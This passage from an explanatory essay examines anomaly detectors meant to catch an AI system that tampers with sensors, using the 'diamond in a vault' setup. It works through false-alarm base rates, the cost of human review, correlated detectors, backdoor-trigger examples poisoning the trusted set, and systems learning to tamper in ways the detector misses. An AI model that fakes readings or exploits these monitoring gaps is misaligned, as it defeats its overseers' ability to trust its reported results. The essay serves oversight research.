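| The colours in front of the cameras | 1% | 1% | 98% |

The explanation that starts at the wall rejects nearly every new defence, but without the middle column it would look like the best of the three. Combining the two kinds of success into one rate would hide this flaw almost as well. If only one success in a hundred is new, the explanation flags about 1.9% of all successes.

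The tampering group also needs to be divided, since an average could hide that a detector catches every plan with separate fakes but misses every plan with a single good decoy. Plans that trap the robber and also interfere with a camera should have their own category, because it isn't obvious whether flagging them is a mistake. Roger and colleagues left comparable cases out of the data they used for scoring the diamond programs.

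The Alignment Research Center expects an ordinary reporter to work in a world this simple, so a good result would be encouraging but would not show that the detector could work in a real vault. The researchers would learn more from a bad result, because the grid has few parts and they could identify which condition in the explanation caused the errors.

### Ten cases in a million

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose that an AI system makes a million decisions that lead to good readings, and 10 of them involve tampering. A detector catches 90% of the tampering and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It then flags

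- 9 of the 10 cases of tampering
- about 10,000 of the 999,990 genuine successes

Only about one flag in 1,100 marks a real anomaly. A false-alarm rate of 5%, as in the experiment on masked diffusion models, would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

This detector is already strong by the standards of the experiments. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.995. For half of the flags to be real while the detector still catches 9 cases, the owner would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 111,000. To confirm a rate that low, she would have to test the detector on several hundred thousand genuine successes.

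If tampering were more common, a larger share of the flags would be real. If 1% of the decisions involved tampering, the same detector would raise about 18,900 flags, and 9,000 of them would be real. Tampering may well be more common among the plans that a search selects than among plans in general, as Xu's lever example showed. The owner should therefore estimate how common tampering is among the plans she would use.

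The 1% is also an average. If the million decisions include 5,000 new defences, all 5,000 could be flagged while the overall rate stays at 1%.

### Sending flags to people

At 15 minutes each, reviewing 10,000 flags would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a missed theft would cost. Suppose a successful theft costs the owner $10 million. Each flag has about a 0.09% chance of being real, so ignoring it carries an expected loss of about $9,000. A $500 review that reliably shows whether the flag is real is therefore well worth the money.

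A second detector could reduce the work. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs little compute to pick out candidates and one that needs more to confirm them. Their own method took about 26 seconds per case on an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a single processor would take about 300 days to check a million cases, but only about three days to check 10,000.

If the second detector also caught 90% of tampering with 1% false alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 100 false alarms and 8 real cases would remain. But detectors often have the same weaknesses. Johnston and colleagues found that three methods based on activations did well and badly on almost exactly the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Adding another detector of the same kind may therefore remove few false alarms. A detector based on attribution was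 less closely correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of evidence did not improve the results.

The reviewers need evidence the AI system could not have faked. If they look at the same camera image and pressure reading as before, they will approve the tampering. The vault's owner can get such evidence by opening the door and testing the diamond by hand.

When no such check is available, *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* suggests another clue. A wrong reading changes only the recorded value, while a change in the underlying process also affects whatever depends on it. A reviewer could therefore check whether everything that should follow from a safe diamond is also normal. This helps with a crude fake but not with one that also imitates the later effects.

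Review also takes time. In the Alignment Research Center's account, Christiano points out that people can respond to a flag by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. He adds that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people may be unable to judge the case after it has been flagged. Reviewing plans before the system carries them out avoids some of this danger. Roger and colleagues note that all of their detectors can be used before an action happens, since they work from the model's predictions.

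### Widening the trusted set

After reviewing the flagged cases, the owner can add the harmless ones to the trusted set and rebuild the explanation. This can save a lot of work if the false alarms have a few common causes. For example, if 10,000 false alarms come from 20 new kinds of defence, she might need to examine only a few dozen examples of each. But if nearly every flag has a different cause, each review removes only one false alarm.

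Reviewers may approve some tampering by mistake. Keenan and colleagues measured the effect by adding examples with a hidden trigger to the trusted set of an image model. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC for detecting the same trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.93 with one way of combining the scores, and from 1.00 to 0.88 with another. Examples with a different trigger made almost no difference.

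With a tolerance ε, a single mistaken approval may be too rare to matter. It does more harm if the owner keeps a list of approved mechanisms, because approving one faked picture would then allow every later use of the same trick. Before she adds a mechanism to the list, she should confirm several cases of it by opening the vault.

### Keeping to familiar kinds of success

The owner could also tell the AI system to use only plans that succeed in familiar ways. She loses little if a familiar plan is nearly as good as the best new one. If walls stop 97% of robbers and trapdoors would stop 98%, she may be happy to do without trapdoors. The restriction does more harm when robbers change their methods. A robber who can get through any wall will take the diamond, even though the system could have stopped him with an unfamiliar plan.

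A restriction of this kind also makes the remaining misses more dangerous. The detector in the example misses one case of tampering in a million decisions. But if the owner asks for the cheapest unflagged plan with good readings, and tampering is cheaper than an honest defence, the search will return the plan that the detector missed, so the detector's 90% success rate gives her very little protection.

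### Rejecting every flagged plan

Discarding every plan the detector flags has the same weakness, because the owner still chooses from the rest. But it requires no reviewers and loses only 1% of the plans in the example, which is acceptable if the plans are interchangeable. With the earlier figures, rejecting a plan without review makes sense if the next best plan is worth at most about $9,000 less.

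Rejecting flagged work is easier to justify during training than in use. Roger and colleagues argue that giving a low reward to good work that looks suspicious matters less than rewarding faked work. They think removing a fixed percentage of the most suspicious cases might be enough in practice. But if the detector flags most new strategies, rejecting flagged work would also train the system to avoid them. A system that loses reward whenever it is flagged may also learn to tamper in ways the detector misses, so the owner would have to measure the error rates again after training.

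### When false alarms are tolerable

False alarms are tolerable when people can settle each case with reasonable effort before any harm is done, for example when the owner can open the vault or check a program's output by hand. It then makes sense to choose a strict explanation and accept many flags, because an unnecessary inspection is better than losing the diamond. Even then, the number of flags has to stay manageable. If Matolcsi is right that a slightly different drilling machine is enough to set off the detector, reviewers could soon have more cases than they can examine carefully.

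False alarms are not tolerable when nobody can tell whether a flagged success is genuine. The owner then has to accept or reject the plan based on the flag alone, and in the example the flag is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. More reviewers would not help, because they would have no better evidence than she has.

False alarms also defeat the purpose of using an AI system for its new ideas. If the owner needs it to stop a robber whom no known defence can stop, every plan that could work is new. A detector that flags all new defences would flag the right plan along with the plans that fake the pictures, so it would not help her choose between them.
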